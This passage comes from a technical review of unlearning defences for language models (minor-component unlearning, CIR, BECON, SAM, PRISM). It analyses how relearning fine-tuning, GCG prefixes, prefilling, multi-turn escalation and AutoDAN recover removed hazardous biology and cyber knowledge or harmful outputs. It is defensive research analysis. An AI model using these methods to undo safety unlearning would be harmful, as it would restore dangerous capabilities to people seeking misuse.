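$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the original, unlearned and relearned models. If a component falls from 10 to 2 during unlearning and rises to 9 during relearning, its recovery is $7/8$, or about 88%.

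Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little during unlearning, and relearning reversed less of their change. The pattern held for NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, for forget sets of different sizes, and for fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. The recovery figures for minor components are less reliable because calculating them means dividing by a change close to zero, which magnifies noise.

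Their theory predicts that after $T$ attack steps

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ a positive constant. This is the quadratic model again, with variance in place of curvature. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 20 steps recover 86% of the first and 2% of the second. After 1,000 steps, the minor component has recovered 63%.

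The derivation needs strong assumptions:

- The hidden states must change in proportion to the weights, which holds only for small changes.
- A training step on one text must shift the hidden states on every other text in the same way.
- The attacker's texts must vary along roughly the same dominant directions as the forget set.
- The gradients must line up with the principal components. For NPO and gradient ascent, Xiao and colleagues argue for this from the fact that the original model is well trained, and do not prove it.

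The proof's last step also has a gap. It goes from how much the attacker's gradients vary along each component to the claim that the hidden states return exponentially to their old values. Large variation along a direction doesn't imply that the average update points back towards those values.

A further argument aims to show that minor components stay hidden even from a patient attacker. Dominant components carry what related texts have in common, so gradients from different texts reinforce one another. Minor components carry details peculiar to each text, and these cancel out in a batch. If a share $s_k$ of a component's variance is common to related texts, the ratio of signal to noise for a batch of $B$ texts is about

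$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,s_k}{1-s_k}}$$

With four texts, this ratio is 6 when the share is 90% and 0.2 when it is 1%. But the ratio grows with $B$, reaching 10 for a batch of 10,000 texts at a share of 1%, so related data would eventually be enough unless the share is exactly zero. The argument also covers only facts that the attacker doesn't have, and an attacker who trains on the forgotten text itself already has the details specific to that text.

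### Unlearning in the minor components

Minor-component unlearning applies this theory. Before computing the forget loss, it removes the mean hidden state and the top $K-1$ principal components:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the mean. With RMU, for example, the forget loss becomes $\|P(h) - c\,u\|^2$. Training then has no direct reason to change the components that an attacker restores most easily. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions for Cyber and Years and 8 for Bio, out of 4,096.

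The table shows accuracy after a held-out attack of up to 100 passes, the same attack in which NPO+SAM failed on Cyber. Lower accuracy is better for the defender, and "minor" marks the versions with minor-component unlearning.

| Method | Cyber | Cyber, minor | Bio | Bio, minor | Years | Years, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
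| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 26.4 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

Redirecting the loss helps in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. On the two WMDP sets, however, it lowers accuracy by less than 4 points unless CIR also filters the weight updates. If the dominant components were the main source of fragility, redirecting the loss should have done more by itself. It didn't, possibly because changing the loss on the hidden states doesn't stop the weight updates from disturbing the dominant components.

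Xiao and colleagues then tested whether the choice of directions matters. Starting from MLP Breaking + CIR, they removed the same number of directions each time but varied which ones. After the attack, the Cyber score was 31.6% with the top components removed, 36.9% with components from the middle of the ranking removed, 37.6% with random directions removed, and 37.2% with nothing removed. Only removing the top components made a difference. On Bio, the scores were 26.4%, 29.3%, 29.7% and 29.7%, in the same order.

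These gaps are small for tests with about 41 and 29 questions. The Cyber result is still fairly convincing, because every value of $K$ from 2 to 32 lowered accuracy to between 31.3% and 33.3%. The Bio result is less stable. Removing two directions raised accuracy after the attack to 36.7%, and leaving the mean in place raised it to 35.4%, while removing 4 to 32 directions lowered it to between 24.2% and 26.4%.

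They also compared checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy before the attack, a control still missing for SAM. On Cyber, the two models started at 23.6% and 23.9%, and the attack raised them to 38.9% without minor-component unlearning and 32.6% with it. But both starting scores are close to chance, so they can't show how deeply each model had suppressed the answers. The model with minor-component unlearning had also trained for 208 steps, compared with 96 for the other, so deeper suppression could explain part of this gain too.

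### Putting the forgetting where the loss is flat

Xiao and colleagues' reading of CIR gives flatness a more convincing role. Consider one layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, an ordinary training step changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g a^\top$. CIR first removes the leading directions from both vectors:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top$$

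A standard approximation gives the curvature of the attacker's loss in such a layer as a product $\alpha_i \beta_j$, where $\alpha_i$ is the average squared size of the inputs along direction $i$ and $\beta_j$ is the average squared size of the output gradients along direction $j$. If the leading values are $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 10$ and the later ones are 1 and 0.1, the curvature falls from 1,000 to 0.1. CIR filters out the leading directions on both sides, which confines the forgetting to directions where the attacker's loss is nearly flat. Gradient descent then reverses the forgetting slowly, with a fraction $(1-\eta\alpha_i\beta_j)^T$ remaining after $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$.

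The sharp directions remain in the model and prevent the attacker from just raising the learning rate, which is the arrangement the quadratic model requires. SAM does not specify the directions. It lowers the slope of the forget loss at the model's final weights, which may be far from the original weights along directions that an attacker can quickly reverse.

This reading assumes that the directions CIR removes match the sharpest directions of the attacker's loss, that the loss is quadratic, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent. It is weaker if the attacker uses Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and so partly evens out differences in curvature. The defender also has to move the weights further along low-curvature directions to raise the loss by the same amount, ten times as far if the curvature is 100 times lower.

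### Plateaus

Nguyen and colleagues start from earlier defences that deliberately distort the attacker's loss to increase its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. When this ratio is large, gradient descent is slow in the worst case, because the sharpest direction limits the learning rate while the flattest one needs a high rate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a slow attack, because the worst case is only an upper limit on how long the attack takes. The loss may still fall quickly if the attack starts on a steep slope.

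They add a second requirement, that the attacker's gradient stay small over a whole region. This differs from low curvature at a point. A straight ramp has no curvature, but gradient descent still moves down it steadily. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers 0.2 units, so five steps cover one unit. On a plateau with a slope of 0.01, the same distance takes 1,000 steps.

Their main result is a lower limit on how far the attacker's loss $L$ remains above its minimum $L^*$. With $r = \sigma_{\min}/\sigma_{\max}$, it has the form

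$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L^* \;\ge\; (1-r)^{3(t+1)}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big) \;-\; C\sum_{i} (1-r)^{3(t-i)}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

where $C$ grows with the learning rate. A large condition number keeps the first term high, but the limit is useful only if the gradient is small at every point $\theta_i$ that the attack passes through. (The published sum leaves out the released weights $\theta_0$, although the proof needs them.) The result assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient. On both the ramp and the plateau, it would cover one unit in about ten steps, as long as the gradient kept pointing the same way.

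BECON adds three terms to the defender's loss. One of these, the plateau term, penalises the drop in the attacker's loss after one simulated step, as Booster does, but gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. The theory requires small gradients along the entire attack, but this term covers only one step. In the unlearning test, that step had length 0.01, the same as SAM's radius.

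The other two terms aim to increase the condition number. BECON splits each batch into small groups, computes a gradient for each, then shrinks the shortest gradient and lengthens the longest. Nguyen and colleagues use these lengths as easily computed stand-ins for the smallest and largest curvature. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, they measured the curvature of one adapter module directly and found that the smallest value fell and the largest rose during training.

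BECON thus makes the attacker's loss sharper in its sharpest direction, the opposite of what SAM is supposed to do. If resistance required low sharpness, BECON should have weakened it. Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON by fine-tuning chat models on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. For Qwen2-7B, with film reviews as the harmless examples, the two condition-number terms alone cut the share of harmful answers from 33.9% to 7.3%. For Llama-2-7B, with school mathematics, they cut it only from 23.9% to 20.1%, while the plateau term alone cut it to 10.4% and all three terms together cut it to 3.7%.

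An attacker with the open weights can train for longer, on harmful examples only. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$:

| Passes over the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. An attacker can also use fewer passes by raising the learning rate, as the quadratic model predicts. Five passes at ten times the learning rate gave 47.9%, close to the 50.2% after 50 passes at the original rate. But the model also predicts that the loss falls fastest at the start, whereas here almost nothing happens for ten passes and then the defence fails. The curve would look like this if the attack crossed a plateau and reached its edge, or if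 the weights changed steadily but affected the answers only after the change passed a threshold.

BECON has no clear advantage over Booster in this table, even though it scored 31.8 to Booster's 18.8 on a measure that averages the safety margin over random weight changes. This is another reason to doubt that resistance to random weight changes predicts resistance to deliberate attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues added BECON's terms to NPO and used the combination to unlearn biology from Zephyr. Three passes of relearning lowered unlearning effectiveness from 0.74 to 0.49 for plain NPO, while NPO+BECON stayed at 0.74. With 60 forget texts, plain NPO fell to 0.37 and NPO+BECON to 0.64.

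Under attacks of the same nominal size, Fan and colleagues' NPO+SAM ended at 0.59 and 0.45. BECON looks better, but Nguyen and colleagues' attack was probably milder, since their plain NPO model kept 0.49 after three passes, while Fan and colleagues' kept 0.37. In their relearning test, Nguyen and colleagues compare NPO+BECON only with plain NPO and don't control for deeper suppression. Their attack of 15 updates is also a poor guide to how long NPO+BECON would last, because on the chat model BECON's protection looked almost complete after five passes but had largely gone by fifty.

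## Does the resistance carry over to jailbreak prompts?

Fan and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also helps against jailbreak prompts, even though it defends against weight changes and prompts don't change the weights. In their test on hazardous biology, NPO+SAM kept its full score under prompts that undid much of plain NPO's unlearning. If that holds generally, one method would protect both downloadable models and models available only through a chat window.

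### Why smoothing the weights might help against changed inputs

Inside a network, a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and passes the result on. An attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ and one who changes the weights by $\Delta$ produce similar results:

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)\,x = Wx + \Delta x$$

Changing a layer's weights $W$ by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta x$ to its output $Wx$, while changing its input $x$ by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$. The later layers receive only the sum, so if training has taught them to tolerate $\Delta x$, they should also tolerate $W\delta$ whenever the two are equal. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* to explain why image classifiers trained with SAM resist altered pictures.

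They don't calculate how large the matching weight change must be, but it is easy to do. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, the smallest weight change that has the same effect as adding $\delta$ to the input is $\Delta = W\delta\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$, which has size $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$. A SAM radius of $\rho$ therefore covers only input changes that move the layer's output by at most $\rho\|x\|$. With Fan and colleagues' radius of 0.01 and an input of length 10, that limit is 0.1. If the output also has length 10, the limit is 1% of the output's length, and only if SAM's whole perturbation is in that one layer. A jailbreak prompt can add dozens of tokens, and nothing keeps their effect on the hidden states that small.

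Zhang and colleagues also analyse a toy classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One "robust" feature equals the label with probability $p$, and a small change cannot flip its sign. Another $n$ features each average only $\eta y$, with noise of variance 1, so each says little about the label but together they help. An attacker can reverse what they indicate by shifting each one slightly more than $\eta$. The classifier resists such attacks better when it relies more on the robust feature, which Zhang and colleagues measure by dividing that feature's weight by the sum of the other weights. They derive this ratio for three kinds of training:

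$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta}, \qquad R_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n(\eta-\epsilon)}, \qquad R_{\text{SAM}} \approx R_{\text{ordinary}}\left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change used in training, to the inputs for adversarial training and to the weights for SAM.

With $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, ordinary training gives a ratio of 0.147. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.05$ doubles it to 0.294, while SAM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises it only to 0.148. To double the ratio, SAM would need a radius of about 1.2, too large for a formula that assumes a small one. The radius has to be judged relative to the weights, because doubling every weight leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) set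 the weights on the weak features to 1, so a radius of 1.2 would be larger than those weights. The theory therefore predicts the direction of SAM's effect correctly but accounts for almost none of its size.

### How much SAM helps image classifiers

The measured effect is much larger than the toy model suggests. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with altered images. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent. The attacks in the middle two columns have a limit on the change to each pixel, and those in the last column have a limit on the total length of the change.

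| Training | Unaltered images | Each pixel, up to 1/255 | Each pixel, up to 2/255 | Total length, up to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 21.2 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 78.0 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 27.2 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 36.2 |
| Adversarial, each pixel up to 1/255 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial, total length up to 16/255 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 31.4 | 57.7 |

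Against the smallest pixel changes, SAM at its largest radius achieves about 31% of the gain from adversarial training with the same pixel limit. When the attacker can change each pixel twice as much, the share falls to 11%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap remains and recommend SAM where a developer can't accept any loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

In the later work by Zhang and colleagues, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, from 3.4% to 25.4%, while two adversarially trained classifiers reached 52.4% and 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues call the accuracy lost through adversarial training "unaffordable", and these two classifiers lost 12 and 18 points on unaltered images. But the milder versions of adversarial training in the table above lose only 2 to 4 points and are still far more robust than SAM.

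These results are evidence that training against weight changes can also protect against input changes, but they don't transfer easily to unlearning. Robustness grew with the radius, and a radius of 0.4 is 40 times the one Fan and colleagues used on a far larger network. The attacker in these tests also had to keep the picture almost unchanged, whereas someone writing a jailbreak prompt can change it as much as they like.

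### The test with adversarial prefixes

Fan and colleagues attacked their unlearned biology models with an enhanced version of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Łucki and colleagues had used against unlearning in 2024. GCG uses a model's gradients to search automatically for a string of tokens, usually meaningless to people, to put in front of the question. The search requires access to the weights, but anyone can type in the resulting string.

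Adding the jailbreak prefix sharply reduced plain NPO's unlearning effectiveness but did not reduce that of NPO+SAM or NPO with random weight noise. Fan and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, and in the text they claim this resistance for just two of their five smoothing methods.

Surprisingly, random noise protected against jailbreak prefixes as well as SAM did, although it gave much less protection against repeated relearning passes. Different properties seem to protect against the two attacks.

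One possible reason follows from the duality argument. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight shifts each entry of a layer's output by about $\sigma\|x\|$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, which seems to be the lowest level Fan and colleagues tried, an input of length 10 gives a shift of about 0.01 per entry, or a total length of 0.64 over 4,096 entries. A SAM perturbation of radius 0.01 can shift the output by a total length of at most 0.1. Random noise may therefore prepare the later layers for much larger disturbances than SAM does, though not for disturbances that an attacker has chosen.

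The strength of this evidence depends on how Fan and colleagues obtained the prefixes. They do not say whether they searched for a new prefix against each defended model, or how many they tried. Their printed examples use the same prefix for both questions and for all three models shown: the original, NPO and NPO+SAM. If they found it by attacking the original or the NPO model, its failure on NPO+SAM shows only that it doesn't transfer. A string tuned to one set of weights can stop working when the weights change for any reason. A simple control would be to try the prefix on a second NPO model trained with a different random seed. If it also failed there, its failure on NPO+SAM would not be evidence that SAM protects against jailbreaks.

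Even a fresh search against each model would cover only one type of attack. Fan and colleagues did not try rephrased questions, role-play or long conversations, none of which depend on gradients. Smoothing might make a gradient-guided search harder while leaving plenty of prompts that still work.

### Resistance or broken output

In the published examples, the NPO+SAM model answers a biology question by repeating a single letter, with or without the jailbreak prefix. Fan and colleagues present the unchanged answer as a sign of robustness, but a model that has stopped answering biology questions altogether would behave the same way.

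The score itself is somewhat more reassuring. If Fan and colleagues had graded the generated text, a model that only repeats a letter would have got every question wrong and scored close to 1. NPO+SAM scored about 0.74, so they probably compared the probabilities of the four answer options instead. If so, the prefix did not make the right option more likely than the others, whatever text the model would have generated.

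Plain NPO also appears to output stray punctuation without an attack, yet the prefix restores a coherent and correct answer, so broken output alone evidently doesn't stop a prefix from working. NPO+SAM may still be more badly damaged on this subject than plain NPO, which would be another form of the deeper suppression that could explain its resistance to relearning.

Asking harmless biology questions with the same prefix would help separate the two explanations. If NPO+SAM answered those sensibly and failed only on the hazardous ones, the result would look like targeted resistance. If it printed the same letter for both, the defence would have disabled the whole subject. Its overall MMLU accuracy is close to plain NPO's, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because MMLU covers so many subjects that damage confined to biology would barely lower the average.

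### Divergence at the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues explain the result by comparing the unlearned and original models one output token at a time, while both are under attack. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Taking the original model's probabilities $p_o$ as the reference and writing $p_u$ for the unlearned model's, it is

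$$\sum_t p_o(t)\,\log\frac{p_o(t)}{p_u(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the original model gives 90% to the answer "D". If the unlearned model gives it 80% and spreads the rest in the same proportions as the original, the divergence is 0.04. If it gives "D" only 1%, the divergence is 3.8.

For plain NPO, the divergence was small at the first few tokens, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that NPO had not properly unlearned them. Smoothing increased the divergence at those tokens. Fan and colleagues connect this to "shallow alignment", a weakness of safety training that Qi and colleagues described in 2025. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, typically into the opening of a refusal, so the rest of the reply is largely unprotected if an attacker gets past them.

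But NPO has the opposite problem to shallow alignment, which changes the first tokens a lot and the later ones hardly at all. Under attack, NPO's first tokens are the ones that have changed too little. The two problems are related only in that the opening of a reply strongly influences what follows.

In a multiple-choice test, the first token is usually the answer letter. When a prefix makes the NPO model choose the same letter as the original model, the divergence at that token must be small. The low divergence is thus almost the same observation as the successful attack and can't explain it. A high divergence doesn't prove forgetting either, since a model that prints one letter over and over differs from the original about as much as possible.

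If Fan and colleagues are right that smoothing protects a model mainly by changing the first few tokens it generates, an attacker who supplies those tokens should get around much of the protection. Yan and colleagues ran this kind of attack while testing a method that smooths the hidden states as well as the weights.

### Training against changes to the hidden states

A prompt can influence an answer only through the hidden states it produces, so a defender could skip the prompts and train the model to behave well when an adversary disturbs those states directly. Sheshadri and colleagues applied this method, called latent adversarial training, to jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and leftover unwanted knowledge in 2024. It avoids a slow search over possible texts, because hidden states are lists of numbers that an optimiser can adjust smoothly. However, many disturbances don't correspond to any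 real prompt, and some real prompts have effects larger than any disturbance used in training.

Combined with RMU, the method repeats two steps. The adversary first finds a disturbance $\delta$ of limited length that makes the model better at predicting the hazardous text. Training then lowers RMU's forget loss with the disturbance in place:

$$\|h(t) + \delta - c\,u\|^2$$

As before, $h(t)$ is the hidden state for token $t$ and $c\,u$ is RMU's fixed random target. The model has to push its hidden states past the target by as much as the adversary pulled them back. In Yan and colleagues' version, the adversary disturbs layer 7, the last layer that RMU changes. RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, so they never learn to ignore the disturbance, and the defence works only by changing the hidden states they receive.

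Yan and colleagues tested this combination against relearning on the Harry Potter books, but not against jailbreaks. It preserved far more general ability than plain RMU, with a retained-knowledge score of 46.4 compared with 14.9, but it gave no protection against fine-tuning. After 50 steps on 100 forget texts, verbatim memorisation rose from 1.0 to 93.9, compared with 2.9 for NPO+SAM after the same attack. RMU itself resists relearning poorly, which makes this a hard case, but the result shows that a model trained to withstand changes to its hidden states can still have no protection against changes to its weights. Whether resistance to weight changes also protects against jailbreak prompts has to be tested separately.

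### How PRISM works

PRISM (probe-guided iterative smoothness minimisation) combines both kinds of smoothing. It starts with a probe, a small classifier that uses the hidden states at one layer to label text as harmful or harmless. The probe averages the hidden states over all tokens and passes the result through two layers of 64 and 32 units.

Yan and colleagues train the probe on hidden states from the original model. For each text, they also shift every entry of the averaged hidden state by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the probe's loss. Training on both the shifted and unshifted states makes the probe's output less likely to change when the hidden state drifts slightly.

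They then freeze the probe and unlearn the model with a combined forget loss:

$$\ell_f(\theta) = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\theta) = -\log p(\text{harmless} \mid h_\theta(x))$$

The new term is low when the probe classes a forget text $x$ as harmless. Its weight $\gamma$ is only 0.05 in most of their experiments. Each training step has four parts:

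1. Find the gradient of the combined forget loss and shift the weights a distance of about 0.01 along it, as SAM does.
2. Compute the forget gradient $g_f$ at the shifted weights and the retain gradient $g_r$ at the original ones.
3. Remove from $g_f$ the part that lies along $g_r$:

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

4. Update the original weights with $g_f^{\perp}$ and $g_r$.

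The third part prevents forget steps from raising the retain loss, at least when the steps are small. With $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (-1, 0)$, an ordinary forget step would raise the retain loss, but a step using the projected gradient $(0, 4)$ leaves it unchanged. The formula also gives $(0, 4)$ when $g_r = (1, 0)$, although the ordinary forget step would then have lowered the retain loss. The projection therefore removes the component of $g_f$ along $g_r$ even when that component would help both goals.

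The probe term is harder to justify. Following Lin and colleagues, Yan and colleagues describe a successful jailbreak as one that moves the hidden state of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. Yet the probe term moves the hidden states of forget texts in the same direction, deep into the region the probe classifies as harmless. Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker then has further to go, but by their own description the attacker is trying to reach this region. The term makes more sense as a way of removing information. If a text about viruses produces much the same hidden states as small talk, the later layers receive less information about viruses.

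Yan and colleagues also measured how far 100 forget texts from the Harry Potter books lie from the probe's decision boundary. The median distance was 0.68 for the original model, 0.73 for NPO+SAM and 0.85 for PRISM. The comparison favours PRISM, which was trained against the same probe. The 10th percentile rose from 0.14 for the original model to 0.61 for NPO+SAM and 0.69 for PRISM, so NPO+SAM achieved most of this increase without using the probe. They don't give the figure for plain NPO, so it is unclear whether SAM contributed.

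### Jailbreak results for PRISM and NPO+SAM

For the jailbreak tests, Yan and colleagues unlearned biology questions together with general harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. They then ran three attacks:

- **Multi-turn:** a conversation that starts innocently and escalates over up to ten turns. Another model wrote the attacker's turns in advance, and every defended model faced the same conversations.
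- **Prefilling:** the attacker supplies the first 15 or 20 tokens of a real answer. These were also the same for every model.
- **AutoDAN:** an automated search for readable prompts, which they ran separately against each defended model.

GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the MMLU accuracy. The prefilling columns are for attacks that prefill 20 tokens.

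| | Llama-2-7B, MMLU | Multi-turn | Prefilling | AutoDAN | Ministral-8B, MMLU | Multi-turn | Prefilling | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 24.2 | 38.6 | 17.8 | 64.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 14.3 |
| NPO | 23.0 | 21.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| NPO with retain loss | 32.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 46.3 | 9.9 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| NPO+SAM | 27.9 | 24.1 | 30.7 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 8.5 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
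| PRISM | 26.2 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 7.8 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

NPO+SAM does worse than plain NPO under most of these attacks. The comparison is unfair to SAM because plain NPO had destroyed the model's general ability, leaving it at chance on MMLU, and a model that can't write a useful answer is hard to jailbreak.

NPO with a retain loss is a better baseline, and the comparison with it on Llama is the best evidence for SAM. The two models had forgotten a similar amount of biology, with 34.4% accuracy for NPO+SAM and 35.6% for the baseline. SAM lowered the success rates of all three attacks, most clearly AutoDAN's, which fell from 10.2% to 0.6%. The AutoDAN result matters more than the other two because Yan and colleagues tuned that attack to each model. However, NPO+SAM had also lost more general ability, and the two models differed in training length and apparently in the weight on the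 retain loss.

Ministral doesn't show the same pattern. Prefilling worked more often against NPO+SAM than against the baseline, even though NPO+SAM was down to chance on MMLU and the baseline kept 46.3%. AutoDAN doesn't separate the methods on Ministral. It succeeded only 0.2% of the time even against a model treated with "task vector" unlearning, which had forgotten nothing and answered 62.8% of the biology questions correctly, so an AutoDAN score near zero on Ministral doesn't show that a model has lost any knowledge.

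The prefilling results on Llama fit the prediction from Fan and colleagues' explanation. With NPO+SAM, AutoDAN almost never succeeded, but prefilling still worked about four-fifths as often as on the original model. Much of the protection disappears once the attacker has supplied the start of the answer. The same is true of plain NPO and PRISM, so this seems to be a general weakness of these unlearned models that SAM neither causes nor fixes.

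PRISM does better than NPO+SAM under nearly every attack, though often only slightly. Almost all the prefilling rates that Yan and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/280, which suggests about 280 test prompts and a standard error of nearly 3 points on Llama, about the same size as PRISM's lead over NPO+SAM in that test. DOOR, a method that combines refusal training with unlearning, did slightly better than PRISM in the multi-turn test on Llama, with an attack success rate of 18.8%, although Yan and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest rate under every attack on that model.

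Much of PRISM's resistance on Llama may come from general damage and indiscriminate refusal. Its MMLU accuracy is barely above chance, and both PRISM and NPO+SAM refused every prompt in XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The refusal result is hard to interpret because the original Llama model refused 87.8% of the prompts and the original Ministral 99.5%. Rates that high suggest a measurement problem, since a usable chat model would answer many of these requests. The evidence for PRISM is more convincing on Ministral, where it kept 38.5% on MMLU and reduced biology accuracy from 55.2% to 32.3%.

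The success rates also measure harmfulness rather than forgotten knowledge. The judge looked for any harmful content, including hate speech and harassment, which a model can write without knowing any virology. In the prefilling attack, the attacker supplies part of the answer. Fan and colleagues measured knowledge directly, by accuracy on the exam questions under attack. Yan and colleagues didn't repeat that test, so their results don't show whether jailbreaks could recover the biology.

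It is also unclear whether the probe, which Yan and colleagues added to defend against jailbreaks, contributes to these results. They tested the effect of removing each of PRISM's components only against relearning, not against jailbreaks. After 100 relearning steps, the model scored 41.0 on questions about the forgotten books without the probe and 33.0 with it. But moving the probe from layer 23 to layer 21 had nearly the same effect as removing it, raising the score from 31.9 to 39.2, so the benefit may be partly chance. Running the jailbreaks on PRISM without the probe would show whether smoothing the hidden states adds to the protection from SAM.
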